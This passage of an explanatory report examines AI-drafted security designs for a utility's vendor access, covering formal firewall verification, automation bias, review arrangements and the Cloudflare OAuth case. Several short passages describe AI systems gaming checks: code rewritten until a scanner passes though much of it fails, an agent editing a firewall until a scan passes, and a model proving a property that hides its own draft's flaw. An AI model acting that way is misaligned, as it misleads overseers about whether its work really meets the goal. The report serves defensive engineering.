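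The models may not be the only cause of these shortcomings. While merging the requirements, the researchers replaced some specific checks, such as isolation testing, with broader ones such as "config review". The study also has no expert-written requirements for comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better. And experts who rate a list one item at a time are judging only what is on it, so even a score of 98.5% for necessity is little help in finding what is missing.

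For the utility, an untestable requirement might read "the gateway shall restrict vendor access appropriately". The engineer could replace it with "the firewall shall block every connection from the office network to the pump controllers". An integrator can test that on installation day, and the backup server's rule would fail.

### What better models may fix

The newest models in these studies date from early 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. The 44% error rate is for Gemini 3 Pro, and a current model's rate may be lower. DefenseWeaver used GPT-4, so its results may also understate what the system could do with a newer model.

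Siddiq and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the choice of model matters. They tested five smaller models on tasks that ranged from recalling facts to designing solutions. One task was to write a threat model for each of 26 small web applications with known weaknesses, and two of the researchers scored the results out of 100. GPT-5-Mini averaged 92.82, while Llama 3.1, an older model, stayed below 49. GPT-5-Mini also met the researchers' strictest standard of reliability at all six levels of difficulty, so the abstract's conclusion that performance "degrades significantly" on the harder tasks does not apply to every model.

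The scoring scheme gives full marks for at least five distinct, well-documented threats, and much of the total depends on the rest of the report, such as its overview and architecture description. GPT-5-Mini's score of 92.82 therefore doesn't mean that it found 93% of the threats. Scores for single answers can also vary widely. On a course project that combined threat modelling with web application security, Llama 3.1 scored 8.5 out of 10 at one randomness setting and 3.5 at another, while GPT-5-Mini scored 6.5.

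Greater skill at programming may not be enough to prevent omissions. Chen and colleagues list each model's result, where available, on SWE-bench, a test of repairing faults in real software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 70.60% of those problems and Llama 4 Scout solved 9.06%. But on a single attempt at the chip and firmware tasks, where the models had to add protections that nobody had requested, they met 32.31% and 30.82% of the security requirements, respectively.

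The utility needs to distinguish failures that a better model could fix from those that depend on information only its own staff can provide.

| Failure | Example at the utility | What a better model might do | What the utility has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | Flaw (b), if the draft states that the controllers support certificates | Read the correct manual and quote it accurately | The exact model and software version of each controller |
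| Omission | Flaw (c), no emergency access | Include a procedure for gateway failures without being asked | Who is on duty at night and what they can do |
| Unstated assumption | Vendors need a two-way connection | List its assumptions, or ask before drafting | What work the vendors do and how much risk is acceptable |
| Familiar pattern in the wrong place | Flaw (a), the office backup server | Notice that the rule defeats the purpose of the segmentation | Whether a control-room machine could make the backups |
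| Untestable requirement | "Restrict vendor access appropriately" | Write a requirement with a clear pass or fail | A test on the installed equipment |

Flaw (a) is the one a better model is most likely to avoid, because the evidence is in the draft. The firewall rule in the table contradicts the purpose given in the text for separating the networks. Finding the contradiction takes careful reading and general knowledge of industrial networks, both of which can improve from one model to the next.

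Flaw (c) comes partly from gaps in general knowledge, so a stronger model will probably allow for gateway failures and add an emergency procedure. But it may lack site details, such as that the night operator works alone or that the pumping station has no mobile signal. A procedure that needs two people or a text message would not work there, even though it would look complete in the document.

Flaw (b) depends most on site knowledge. A model can't tell from general knowledge which controllers this utility bought or whether anyone has updated their software. A better model might ask for these details, which would be better than guessing. But if the inventory is out of date, even a model that reasons perfectly would design for the wrong equipment.

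Supplying those details can expose sensitive data, which the security agencies advise against sharing with outside AI models. The utility can reduce the exposure by running a model on its own machines, or by giving an outside model the controllers' types and functions without network addresses, diagrams or the site's name. With the second option, the engineer has to add the missing details afterwards and check whether the design still works.

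## What automated checks can establish

A reader could easily miss flaw (a) in the utility's draft, because the backup server's rule is one line among a few dozen and its purpose sounds reasonable. Software can find the flaw in a fraction of a second if someone first writes down what the firewall must never allow. An automated check is a test, scan or proof that software runs, with a result that doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgement. It suits questions that have a definite answer and concern something written precisely, such as whether a firewall accepts a particular connection.

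### Asking a solver for a forbidden connection

*Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2016) describes SecGuru, a tool that checks firewall and router rules in Microsoft's Azure cloud. SecGuru uses a solver, a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. The utility's engineer can use the same method in four steps.

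The first step is to state the property that no office machine may reach a pump controller except through the vendor gateway. The gateway opens its own connection to the controllers, so packets from it arrive at the firewall in front of them with the gateway's address as the source. For that firewall, the property means it must not accept any packet sent from an office address to a controller's address.

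Next, the engineer lists the rules. These are a simplified version with invented addresses:

| Rule | Source | Destination | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vendor gateway, 10.4.0.5 | Controllers, 10.3.0.0 to 10.3.0.255 | Allow |
| 2 | Two control-room machines, 10.2.0.11 and 10.2.0.12 | Controllers | Allow |
| 3 | Backup server, 10.1.0.20 | Controllers | Allow |
| 4 | Office network, 10.1.0.0 to 10.1.255.255 | Controllers | Deny |

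The firewall applies the first rule that matches a packet and blocks any packet that matches none.

The third step turns the table into a formula. Each rule becomes a condition on the packet's source and destination. Condition r3, for example, is true when the source is 10.1.0.20 and the destination lies between 10.3.0.0 and 10.3.0.255. An "allow" rule accepts its own packets plus whatever the later rules accept, while a "deny" rule removes its packets from whatever the later rules accept. After the last rule, the firewall accepts nothing. The four rules therefore become:

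accepted = r1 or (r2 or (r3 or (not r4 and false)))

This simplifies to "r1 or r2 or r3". Rule 4 has dropped out. It comes after rule 3, so it can't stop the backup server, even though it appears to block the whole office and might reassure a reader.

Finally, the engineer asks the solver for a source in the office range and a destination in the controller range that the firewall accepts. Rules 1 and 2 don't help, because their sources are outside the office. Rule 3 does, so the solver returns a counterexample such as source 10.1.0.20 and destination 10.3.0.7. The engineer looks up the source and finds the backup server. Once the engineer deletes rule 3, the solver proves that no such pair exists. That result covers all 16,777,216 combinations of office and controller addresses, and the solver doesn't have to try them one by one. (A full encoding also includes ports and protocols.)

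A firewall that blocked everything would pass this check too, so the engineer also needs properties for traffic that must get through, such as connections from the gateway to every controller. Jayaraman and colleagues call both kinds of property "contracts", and Azure uses them to test rule changes before deployment. Its engineers used them to cut one old list of more than 3,000 rules to fewer than 1,000 without a major outage. Microsoft says the tool replaced manual "what-if" reviews of such changes.

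SecGuru can also compare two versions of a rule table and list the traffic that only one of them accepts. If an AI system regenerated the utility's table, this list would show the engineer which traffic the new version starts or stops accepting, even if it had reordered every line.

### From one firewall to the whole network

The check above covers direct connections through one firewall. If office staff can log in remotely to a control-room machine, an attacker could go from the office to that machine and then to the pumps without any packet violating the property.

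The software needs a model of the network to find longer routes. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) represents a network as a graph and follows each type of traffic from device to device. Software can then check whether traffic reaches a destination, passes through a required firewall or gets stuck in a loop. The survey adds that these properties should also hold during installation, because a half-finished change can open a path. But a remote login starts a new connection, so packet tracing alone won't reveal the two-step attack. The engineer has to tell the software which machines accept logins.

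In larger networks, routers choose paths automatically and change them when a link fails. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) explains that a verifier can cover every such failure only by modelling how the routers behave. Real router software departs from the published standards and changes between releases, so that model may be wrong. In a survey the paper cites, network operators' most common reason for not using verifiers was that the tools didn't support the features their networks run.

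### Access policies and login protocols

A solver can also check an access policy. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) do this for policies written in the Cedar language. Their system uses written requirements to build "floors", which are requests the policy must allow, and "ceilings", which limit what it may allow. In their example, a band's members and producer may download its tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. When they deleted the embargo rule by hand, the solver returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track.

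For the utility, a floor could require that the pump vendor can update the pumps it maintains, and a ceiling could confine each vendor to its own equipment.

A login protocol needs a different tool, because an attacker may intercept, alter or replay its messages. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) describes Tamarin, a protocol verifier that takes a model of the protocol, a simplified model of cryptography and the properties to prove. Its proofs cover any number of sessions. *AutoTam* (2026) reports that researchers have used Tamarin on TLS, which protects web connections, on the EMV standard for payment cards and on 5G key agreement. The attacker in these models controls the network but can't break the encryption, so the proofs don't cover a guessed password or a programming error in the gateway.

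*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) shows how much work formal analysis can take. Its models of four protocols run to 11,949 lines. Tamarin checked their 529 properties in under 100 seconds and disproved 101 of them, as the researchers expected, which showed that the modelled protocols permit behaviour those properties rule out. Tamarin used another 269 properties to check that the protocols can run or reach a particular state. Such checks matter because a model in which no login ever succeeds would satisfy every secrecy property. A small utility would do better to buy a gateway that uses a well-studied protocol than to commission proofs of a new one.

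### Why the other two flaws pass

The firewall check finds neither flaw (b), the certificates, nor flaw (c), the missing emergency access.

The formula contains only addresses, so it gives the same answer whether or not the controllers support certificates. The engineer could add a term for certificate support. But if the engineer takes its value from the draft, the solver will treat the draft's false claim as true and may prove that nobody can log in without a certificate. If the engineer takes the value from the manufacturer's manual instead, the solver will report a contradiction. Sahu and colleagues' solver for choosing components could do much the same.

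Flaw (c) passes the check because the property still holds when the gateway is down, since no office machine can reach a controller. The vendor can't reach one either. To expose the flaw, the engineer needs another property, for example that an authorised person can still reach every controller if any one device fails. The solver would then return the failed gateway as a counterexample. But an engineer who thinks to write that property has already more or less found the flaw. A second gateway would satisfy the new property even if the night operator didn't know how to switch to it.

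### A proof of the wrong property

A proof shows that a design has the property someone wrote down, which may not be the property they wanted. *claimcheck* (2026) illustrates this with a program that should sort a list. The written property requires the output to be in increasing order, but not to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list therefore passes, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The verifier can't detect the missing requirement because it isn't given the original request in English.

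The risk grows when an AI system writes both the design and the property. Suppose the utility's manager asks the model to prove that its own draft is secure. The draft's central rule covers only vendors, so the model could reasonably write a property about vendors' connections. The solver would then give the manager a valid proof to show the board, even though flaw (a) was still in the design.

In *MASTA* (2026), AI agents turn a protocol description into both the Tamarin model and the properties to prove. *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which a person reviews the language model's structured draft before software generates the formal model.

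Vatsa and colleagues measured how often wrong checks cause errors. They gave their system 200 sets of requirements for which they had independently built correct policies. It completed 197 policies, all of which passed the checks the system had built from the requirements. But 19 of them differed from the correct policy, in every case because the checks were wrong. In 17 of those cases, the checks required the policy to allow requests that it should have denied.

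The system still did much better than the same model on its own, which produced a correct policy in 132 of the 200 cases. But the requirements were clearer than most real ones, because a language model had written them from structured specifications. An organisation with vaguer documents should expect more wrong checks.

### What a person still has to read

*AutoCedar* splits the requirements into small pieces, and a person or another model approves each one beside its source sentence. The policy's vocabulary needs the same review. If it contains only a role called "band member", a member of any band can download the album, and Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can detect this. Likewise, a utility whose policy recognises only "vendor" couldn't stop the pump vendor from changing the chlorine equipment.

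| What the engineer reads | What to ask | Example at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Does each name cover the right machines? | "Office network" leaves out the guest Wi-Fi |
| Prohibitions | Would this forbid every case we fear? | The property mentions vendors but not office machines |
| Requirements for access | What must still work, including after a failure? | Nobody has required access when the gateway is down |
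| Facts the proof assumes | Who confirmed this, and from what source? | The controllers check certificates |

The engineer should also test each property on cases with known answers. For example, if someone puts the backup server's rule back into a copy of the table, the check must fail. If it passes, the property is wrong. *AuXSpec* (2026) similarly tests AI-written program specifications against examples.

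Another approach, used in *claimcheck*, is to have one model describe the formal property in plain English without seeing the request, and a second model compare that description with the request. This would help with the sorting program, but it can't reveal a requirement that nobody stated. AI judges also miss errors. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a benchmark in which running the specifications caught mistakes that an AI judge had overlooked.

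Researchers disagree about whether people will do this reading. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that once developers stop reviewing AI-generated code, formal specifications are the only scalable way to check that it matches what they wanted. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, warns that somebody still has to validate the specifications, and that developers who habitually accept every change will be the weakest part of the process. His warning matters more for large systems. The utility's firewall might need half a dozen properties, which an engineer can read in an hour, but *AutoCedar* produced 79 checks for the requirements of a conference-management system.

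### Scans and tests

A proof about the rule table doesn't cover the equipment, so the utility also needs checks on what the integrator installs. A configuration scan compares settings with a list of known problems, such as default passwords, outdated software and unnecessary services. It could easily miss flaw (a), because a rule for one named server looks suitably narrow.

Scanners can also rate code highly when it doesn't work. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, January 2026) audited three methods for making language models write safer code. It compared results from CodeQL, a scanner that looks for insecure patterns without running the code, with results from tests that ran it.

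| Method | Rated secure by CodeQL | Passed tests of both security and function | Didn't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

CodeQL's figures are 7.4 to 21.6 times those from the tests. The abstract describes the 37 to 60% as a share of the outputs rated "secure", but the detailed results calculate it as a share of all the outputs the methods should have produced. The exact multiples are also doubtful because the paper reports higher success rates when code must pass the tests and three other checks than when it must pass the tests alone, which shouldn't be possible.

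The audit covered only Python and old models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, so current models would probably break far less code. The scanner still couldn't detect whether the code works, because it doesn't run what it examines. PromSec rewrites code until a scanner finds no more problems, and 60% of its output didn't work. An AI agent that keeps editing the utility's firewall until a scan passes could also produce a configuration that doesn't work, for instance one that blocks the vendors altogether.

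Tests of the installed system avoid this problem, but someone has to decide what to test. In *Towards Leveraging LLMs to Generate Abstract Penetration Test Cases from Software Architecture*, Jafari, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked two models in March 2026 to suggest attacks based on design documents. Each suggestion included a weakness, an entry point and a target. The systems included a power grid whose control network connects to the office network through a VPN, an encrypted link, and one in which a service technician may read a machine's logs only after the machine has failed. One suggested test was to request the logs while the machine was running normally, in case the software checked only the technician's role.

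Gemini 3 Pro did best with one example in the prompt, when experts rated 14 of its 15 suggestions useful and 13 correct. With several examples, only six were correct. GPT-5.2 had nine to 11 correct, depending on the prompt. Some suggestions referred to components that didn't exist. The experts were also involved in the study, GPT-5.2 helped with part of the rating, and nobody carried out the tests.

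Such suggestions could save the utility's tester some time. A model might well propose trying to reach a controller from the backup server. But Jafari and colleagues asked only about five weaknesses in access control, so a utility that copied their prompt wouldn't get a test that switches off the gateway. Testers can also try only some of the possible attacks, so failing to find a weakness often means only that the search never reached it, as Livshits argues about AI attackers.

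### AI-written proofs and configurations on real systems

The best-known example of verified software is seL4, an operating system kernel. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) puts its size at 8,700 lines of C and about 600 of assembly, with roughly 200,000 lines of proof scripts. The length of such proofs explains the interest in having AI write them. The same paper reports a 53.88% success rate in one evaluation of its AI prover. A failed attempt wastes time but does little harm, because separate software checks each proof and rejects invalid ones. But progress on benchmarks may not carry over to complex systems. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) notes that common benchmarks largely omit programs that do several things at once or share memory.

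Evidence on network configurations is thinner. *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (2026) tested free chatbots on a small emulated network. ChatGPT's router settings worked fully and Gemini's nearly did, while Le Chat's left the routing tables incomplete. The researchers haven't yet tested access lists or firewalls, where flaw (a) lies. In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026), models repaired fewer faulty networks as the number of simultaneous faults rose. Livshits reports better results for Astrogator, which takes AI-generated programs for setting up computers and checks them against a formal description the user has confirmed. It verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones.

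AI can also extend the checking tools. Protogeros and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 add three routing features to a verifier, at a cost of about $19 to $42 per feature. A second agent created new test cases, and the first corrected the verifier whenever its results differed from those of a reference. For one feature, both models initially followed the published standard, and the tests showed that the reference chose routes in a different order. By the end of every run, the verifier fully agreed with the reference.

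That agreement covers only the cases tested, and for two of the three features the reference was a model of a network rather than router software in operation. The researchers acknowledge the first limit and point out that hand-written verifiers don't come with proofs either. An organisation that relies on an AI-extended verifier should first try it on configurations whose behaviour its staff have measured on their own equipment.

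## Arranging the human review

A solver can find flaw (c), the missing emergency access, only after somebody, usually a reviewer, has thought of the gateway failing. Whether the reviewer thinks of this depends partly on when they first see the draft. Usually the AI system writes the design and a person then checks it, which is quick because correcting a document normally takes less time than writing one. But a person who starts from a finished draft tends to examine what it contains, so they may miss that the utility's draft doesn't cover gateway failures.

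### Evidence that people overlook what a machine overlooked

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A person may accept something wrong. For example, an engineer might keep the backup server's rule because the draft gives a plausible reason for it. A person may also miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out, and flaw (c) makes this error more likely.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both errors in a 1999 laboratory experiment. Participants did a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without it did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it failed to report, and some followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments.

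That experiment is old, and watching instruments is very different from reading a network design. A field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), which Siddique cites, is closer to office work. It involved 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. The researchers chose one task because it was beyond the AI's ability, and on that task consultants with the AI did 19 percentage points worse than those without it. On other tasks the AI improved their work. A current model might well solve the task that GPT-4 could not, but a utility faces the same difficulty as the consultants, because it can't tell beforehand which parts of a remote-access design are beyond the AI's ability.

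Telling reviewers to be careful probably won't help much. In a 2010 research review, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed automation bias more to how attention works than to carelessness. They found it in both experts and novices, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it.

Changing the order of work looks more promising. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested ways of making people think before they relied on an AI's suggestion, including having them decide before seeing it. These measures reduced over-reliance, but participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that worked best. A utility that requires its reviewers to decide first should therefore expect them to complain.

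None of these experiments involved engineers reviewing an AI-generated security design, so they show that the effect exists but not how large it would be at the utility.

### How a draft narrows the search

Siddique has turned these findings into a mathematical model of safety analysis, the process in which engineers try to list everything about a system that could cause harm. He describes four ways an AI draft makes a reviewer less likely to find what is missing from it, and assigns each a number for how much of the reviewer's ability remains.

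1. **Framing (0.8).** The draft suggests what counts as a relevant problem. If it discusses only attackers and logins, a broken gateway may seem off the subject. The reviewer can still think of about 80% of the possible problems.
2. **Attention (0.3).** Checking what the draft contains is a bounded task with visible progress, while a search for what it lacks has no obvious end. The reviewer spends about 70% of the effort on checking, which leaves 30% for the search.
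3. **Confidence (0.7).** A reviewer who thinks of a problem that the AI didn't list may doubt their own judgement. They keep about 70% of such findings.
4. **Time (0.6).** Managers who see an AI produce an analysis in minutes shorten the schedule, for example from 40 hours to 24.

Each effect reduces what the others have left, so the effects multiply, and 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 is about 0.10. Siddique assumes that a person working alone, with enough time, finds 85% of all problems. The same person reviewing a draft would find only 8.6% of the problems the AI had missed.

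Older studies of AI-written hazard analyses suggest why checking can take so much of the effort. Siddique cites one from 2024 in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 had listed. A reviewer with that many corrections to make may postpone the search for omissions and never get to it.

### Four arrangements and their formulas

Siddique compares four ways of dividing the work. In the formulas below, h is the share of problems a person finds alone (0.85), a is the share the AI finds (0.65), n is the number of people, and c is the product of the four numbers above (0.1008).

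| Arrangement | Who does what | Share of problems found | Siddique's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft-checking ("serial dependency") | The AI drafts and people review | a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − c × h)^n] | 68%, one person |
| Independent analysis | People and the AI work separately, then a lead analyst combines the results | 1 − r × s − (1 − r) × (1 − h)^n × (1 − a) | 88%, three people |
| Clerical use ("tool augmentation") | People do all the analysis; the AI formats it and adds references to standards | h × (1 − e × g) | 84% |
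| Human-first ("human-initiated exploration") | A person analyses the system, the AI looks for gaps, and the person decides which suggestions to keep | h + (1 − h) × k × (1 − v) × a | 90%, one person |

In a draft-checking example with 100 problems, the AI finds 65, and Siddique assumes that the reviewer keeps them all. The reviewer then finds three of the remaining 35 (8.6%), for a total of 68. The same person would have found 85 working without the AI and without the time pressure.

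Adding reviewers does little because they all start from the same draft. A second reviewer raises the total from 68 to about 71, and it would take ten reviewers to match one person working alone with enough time.

In the human-first arrangement, the person finds 85 of the 100 problems before the AI sees anything. The AI could find 65% of the other 15, but the person's analysis narrows its search (v is 0.3), and the person accepts only some of its suggestions (k is 0.7). The AI therefore adds about five problems, for a total of 90.

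For independent analysis, r (0.3) measures how much the people and the AI share blind spots, and s (0.4) is the chance that a shared blind spot hides a problem from all of them. Their product is 0.12, so the result can't exceed 88% however many people take part.

Clerical use works only if the AI's task really is clerical. Siddique puts the chance that it isn't at 3% (e), and assumes that such a mistake affects half of the problems (g). At the utility, an engineer might ask an AI system to tidy a list of threats into a table, and the system might merge "an attacker takes over the gateway" with "the gateway breaks down", which would remove flaw (c) from the list. If the chance of such mistakes rose to 15%, the formula would give 79%, though Siddique prints 80%.

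### Comparing like with like

The values are illustrative. Siddique chose them to be consistent with research on automation bias, but he states that nobody has measured them in safety engineering and calls for experiments to measure them. He claims that his general conclusions hold for a wide range of values, but they do need the effects to be fairly strong. If each of the four effects reduced the reviewer's ability by only 10%, one person checking a draft would find 84.5% of the problems, almost as many as they would find working alone.

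The printed results also compare the arrangements under unequal conditions. Independent analysis gets three people, while draft-checking gets one person with 60% of the normal time. The human-first figure assumes no time pressure, although Siddique's definition of that arrangement includes it. The next table gives every arrangement one person and applies his rule that a person with 60% of the time finds 60% as much.

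| Arrangement, one person | Full time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 85% | 51% |
| Draft-checking | 70% | 68% |
| Independent analysis | 84% | 76% |
| Clerical use | 84% | 50% |
| Human-first | 90% | 67% |

With full time, human-first review is the best and draft-checking is clearly the worst. With 60% of the time, human-first review loses its advantage, and a person who checks a draft finds more than someone who works without AI. A utility that tells its engineer to write an analysis first but allows no extra hours for it should therefore expect little benefit. Based on these numbers, the engineer needs about 92% of the full time for human-first review to match what they could do unaided.

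The 84% for independent analysis is too low. The person alone finds 85% of the problems, and combining their list with the AI's can only add to that. The error comes from the allowance for shared blind spots, which is too large for a single person who misses so few problems. Siddique's formula also leaves out the time spent combining the lists.

Siddique also misstates how good an AI must be before checking its draft is as good as having a person work alone. He prints a threshold of 0.74, but his formula, h × (1 − c) / (1 − c × h), gives 0.764 / 0.914, or about 0.84. With an AI that found 74% of the problems, draft-checking would find only 76%. The error would matter if a vendor claimed that its tool finds 80%, because the tool would pass the printed threshold but not the correct one.

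A good enough AI would pass both. If it found 90% of the problems, draft-checking would reach 91% and human-first review 92%, so the order would hardly matter. Models have been improving quickly, and the case for human-first review may weaken as they do. But the utility can't calculate its AI's score on its own design, because that would require a complete list of the design's problems, and a utility with that list wouldn't need the review.

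The formulas also leave out wrong content. Siddique assumes that the reviewer judges everything in the draft perfectly, so the 70% of effort spent on checking produces nothing in his calculation. At the utility, the engineer would use that effort to find the backup server's rule and the certificates that the controllers can't handle. The formulas count all problems equally, too, whether they would cause a nuisance or leave a town without water.

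The utility's AI system missed flaw (c). On Siddique's numbers, a hurried engineer who starts from the AI's draft has about a 9% chance of noticing it. An engineer who analyses the system before reading the draft has an 85% chance with enough time and a 51% chance in a hurry. These figures assume that the problems an AI misses are no harder for people to find than other problems, which is optimistic when both learned from the same textbooks.

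### Cloudflare's login library

Experts who know a rule can still fail to notice that it is missing, as a case at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, shows. In March 2025, Cloudflare had a new software library for OAuth, the protocol behind many "allow this app to access your account" pages. Cloudflare states in the documentation that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the library, and that security experts who already knew the relevant standards checked every line against them.

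Kenton Varda, the engineer who led the work, called it "a pretty ideal use case" because the library implements a well-known standard with a clear specification (quoted in Willison, 2025). He built the library in a few days and estimated that writing it by hand would have taken weeks or months.

With OAuth, an app sends the user to a service's authorization page and supplies a return address. If the user agrees, the service sends a temporary code to that address, and the app exchanges the code for access. The service must check that the app has registered the address. Otherwise, an attacker can send a victim to the page with the attacker's own return address and collect the code.

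Cloudflare's library checked the address when the app exchanged the code, but not at the authorization page, where the check matters much more. According to OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, an attacker could potentially impersonate a victim by luring them to a malicious website. The attack worked only if the victim had approved the app before and the service automatically approved returning apps.

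A second advisory on the same day, OSV's *GHSA-qgp8-v765-qxx9* (2025), concerned PKCE, an extra protection that ties the code to the app that requested it. The library included PKCE, but an attacker could bypass the check. Cloudflare fixed both problems in version 0.0.5, and the databases rate both as moderate severity.

The library's author knew the rule about return addresses and had thought about it a lot during the design, but he admits in the first advisory that he "forgot to actually make sure the check was in the code".

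He did catch a serious error in what Claude wrote. The library stores some user data in encrypted form, and Claude had taken an access token and used the same calculation to produce both the token's ID and the key for unlocking the data. The library stored that ID next to the encrypted data, so anyone who obtained the stored records could have unlocked them. The project's history contains his instruction to Claude to fix this. He could see the faulty calculation in the code, whereas there was no code to see for the missing address check.

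The review's thoroughness is open to dispute. An outside OAuth specialist who looked at the code briefly found that one developer had made 21 changes directly to the main version on the first day, with no sign of review. This doesn't prove that Cloudflare's statement was wrong, because engineers can review code without leaving a trace in its history. The specialist also found that the tests covered only basic functions and that the code generated slightly biased token IDs, though the bias probably wasn't exploitable. Ory's *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto* alleges fundamental design flaws despite the expert review, but Ory sells competing identity software.

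That October, a GitHub contributor, roerohan (2025), pointed out that the function that completes an authorization still trusted whatever return address the app passed to it. Varda replied that another check was reasonable, but that apps were responsible for keeping the request away from attackers. The contributor had often seen apps send the whole request through the user's browser, where an attacker could alter it. Cloudflare accepted the extra check on 20 October. The developers of the library and of an app could each have reviewed their own code carefully and still left this gap, because each expected the other to protect the address. The utility could have the same problem if it assumed the gateway's vendor had planned for outages and the vendor assumed the utility had.

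One case can't show that AI-written code is worse than human code. Nobody wrote the same library by hand for comparison, and the advisory describes the missing check as a well-known, basic mistake, so people evidently make it too. The case also can't show that the order of review caused the mistake. The author's design included the check, so the error was in the implementation, and the case is only indirect evidence about reviewing designs.

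This case counts against a simple version of human-first review. Varda had the right requirement in mind before Claude wrote the code, but the code still didn't meet it. A written list would have helped if someone had taken each requirement of the standard and looked for the code that met it. Reading every line, however carefully, starts from the existing code, so it can't reveal missing code. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-4143*, the fix came with a test that the library rejects an invalid return address. If someone had derived that test from the standard before release, it would have failed and exposed the problem.

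### A review procedure for the utility

The utility already has an AI draft, but reviewers who haven't read it can still do a human-first review. Suppose the utility picks the control systems engineer who will sign, a technician who maintains the pumps, and an operator who works nights. The manager can't be a reviewer, having already read the draft. Starting without the draft also fits the engineering rules on responsible charge.

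The times below are suggestions for a design with a few dozen firewall rules.

| Stage | What happens | Have the reviewers seen the draft? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Brief | The manager describes the task, the equipment and the staff on one page, leaving out the draft's solution | No | 1 hour |
| 2. Own threats | Each reviewer separately lists what someone could attack, what could fail, and what staff would do about it | No | 2 hours each |
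| 3. Merging | The engineer combines the lists and dates the result | No | 1 hour |
| 4. Comparison | For each item, the reviewers find the part of the draft that deals with it or write "absent" | Yes | 3 hours |
| 5. Verification | The engineer checks the draft's facts and rules against manuals and equipment | Yes | 1 to 2 days |
| 6. Search for omissions | The reviewers look for problems that neither their list nor the draft covers | Yes | 3 hours, on a separate day |

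The brief should state that vendors need to maintain the pump controllers remotely, and should avoid the words "vendor gateway". If the brief mentions the gateway, all three reviewers will start by thinking of ways to attack the gateway, and they might not ask whether vendors need a two-way connection.

Starting from nothing is difficult, so in stage 2 the reviewers can ask three questions about every machine, connection and person in the brief. What happens if it fails or is absent? What happens if an attacker controls it? What would the staff do in the first hour? The reviewers should answer separately, because once the engineer has spoken, the operator may decide that a worry about the night shift is too trivial to mention.

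When merging the lists, the engineer removes duplicates but keeps items that only one person wrote. A vote among three reviewers with different jobs would probably remove these items, just as a vote among the AI models in the cyber range study would have removed requirements that only one model proposed.

Reviewers compare the draft with their own list before verifying it, because verification can fill whatever time is available. They work through the list and consult the draft only to see whether it covers each item. An item marked "absent" stays open until someone deals with it or writes down a sound reason why it doesn't matter. A vendor's promise that the gateway will work 99.9% of the time, for instance, isn't enough to dismiss an item about outages, because it still allows nearly nine hours of outage a year. This rule is meant to counter the self-doubt that Siddique describes, since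 a reviewer no longer has to prove the draft wrong to keep an item open.

Stage 6 is necessary because the draft adds equipment that wasn't in the brief. The reviewers couldn't have listed failures of the gateway, its login service or its log server in stage 2 because they didn't yet know the draft would include them. They now ask their three questions about each addition. Once they have done their own thinking, they give their list to an AI system and ask what is missing. It may suggest a threat that all three reviewers overlooked.

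Before the review starts, the manager should agree in writing to the time reserved for stage 6, and nobody should use that time to correct errors from stage 5. If the project is late, the manager can protect this time by postponing installation or reducing the scope, for instance by giving remote access to one vendor first. An organisation that generates designs every day can't give each one this much attention and will have to choose the ones that need it.

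### Finding the missing emergency access

Suppose first that the engineer starts from the draft, which describes the gateway, the login, the firewall rules and the logs. The engineer spends a day on these, learns from a manual that the controllers can't handle certificates, and removes the backup server's rule. Both corrections are useful, and the engineer could reasonably think the review has gone well. But nothing in the draft has prompted the engineer to consider what happens when the gateway is down.

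With the procedure, the night operator's list from stage 2 might contain this entry: "A pump trips at 3 a.m. and the vendor can't connect. I'm alone. Last time I got the spare modem out of the cupboard." The operator has never heard of the gateway. The entry comes from experience of bad nights, which the engineer may not have.

In stage 4, the reviewers look for the part of the draft that deals with this entry. The draft allows vendors to connect only through the gateway and gives no instructions for when they can't, so the reviewers write "absent". If the operator had forgotten the entry, the reviewers could still have found the gap in stage 6, where the first question about the gateway is what happens if it stops working.

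The finding gives the engineer the property that the solver lacked. The operators can rehearse an emergency procedure that one person can carry out at night. The entry about the modem is useful in its own right because, with it, the engineer knows to look in the cupboard and check whether anyone has left a modem connected.

### Keeping the review honest

An AI system can produce a new version of the design within minutes of receiving the reviewers' comments. Ory argues that this wears experts out, because they come to understand generated code in detail and then the next prompt changes it substantially. The utility's reviewers have also seen the first version, so they can't start afresh. But their list is still valid, and they can repeat stage 4 with the new version in a few hours. They should repeat it in full, since a model asked to add an emergency procedure may also have changed the firewall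 rules.

The engineer should record the stage at which each problem was found. If the reviewers found most omissions in stage 2, the early work is proving useful. If they found none there over several designs, they may have been filling in the list as a formality, or the designs may have been simple enough for a lighter review. After a few years, the utility would have its own rough figures for some of the quantities Siddique had to assume.

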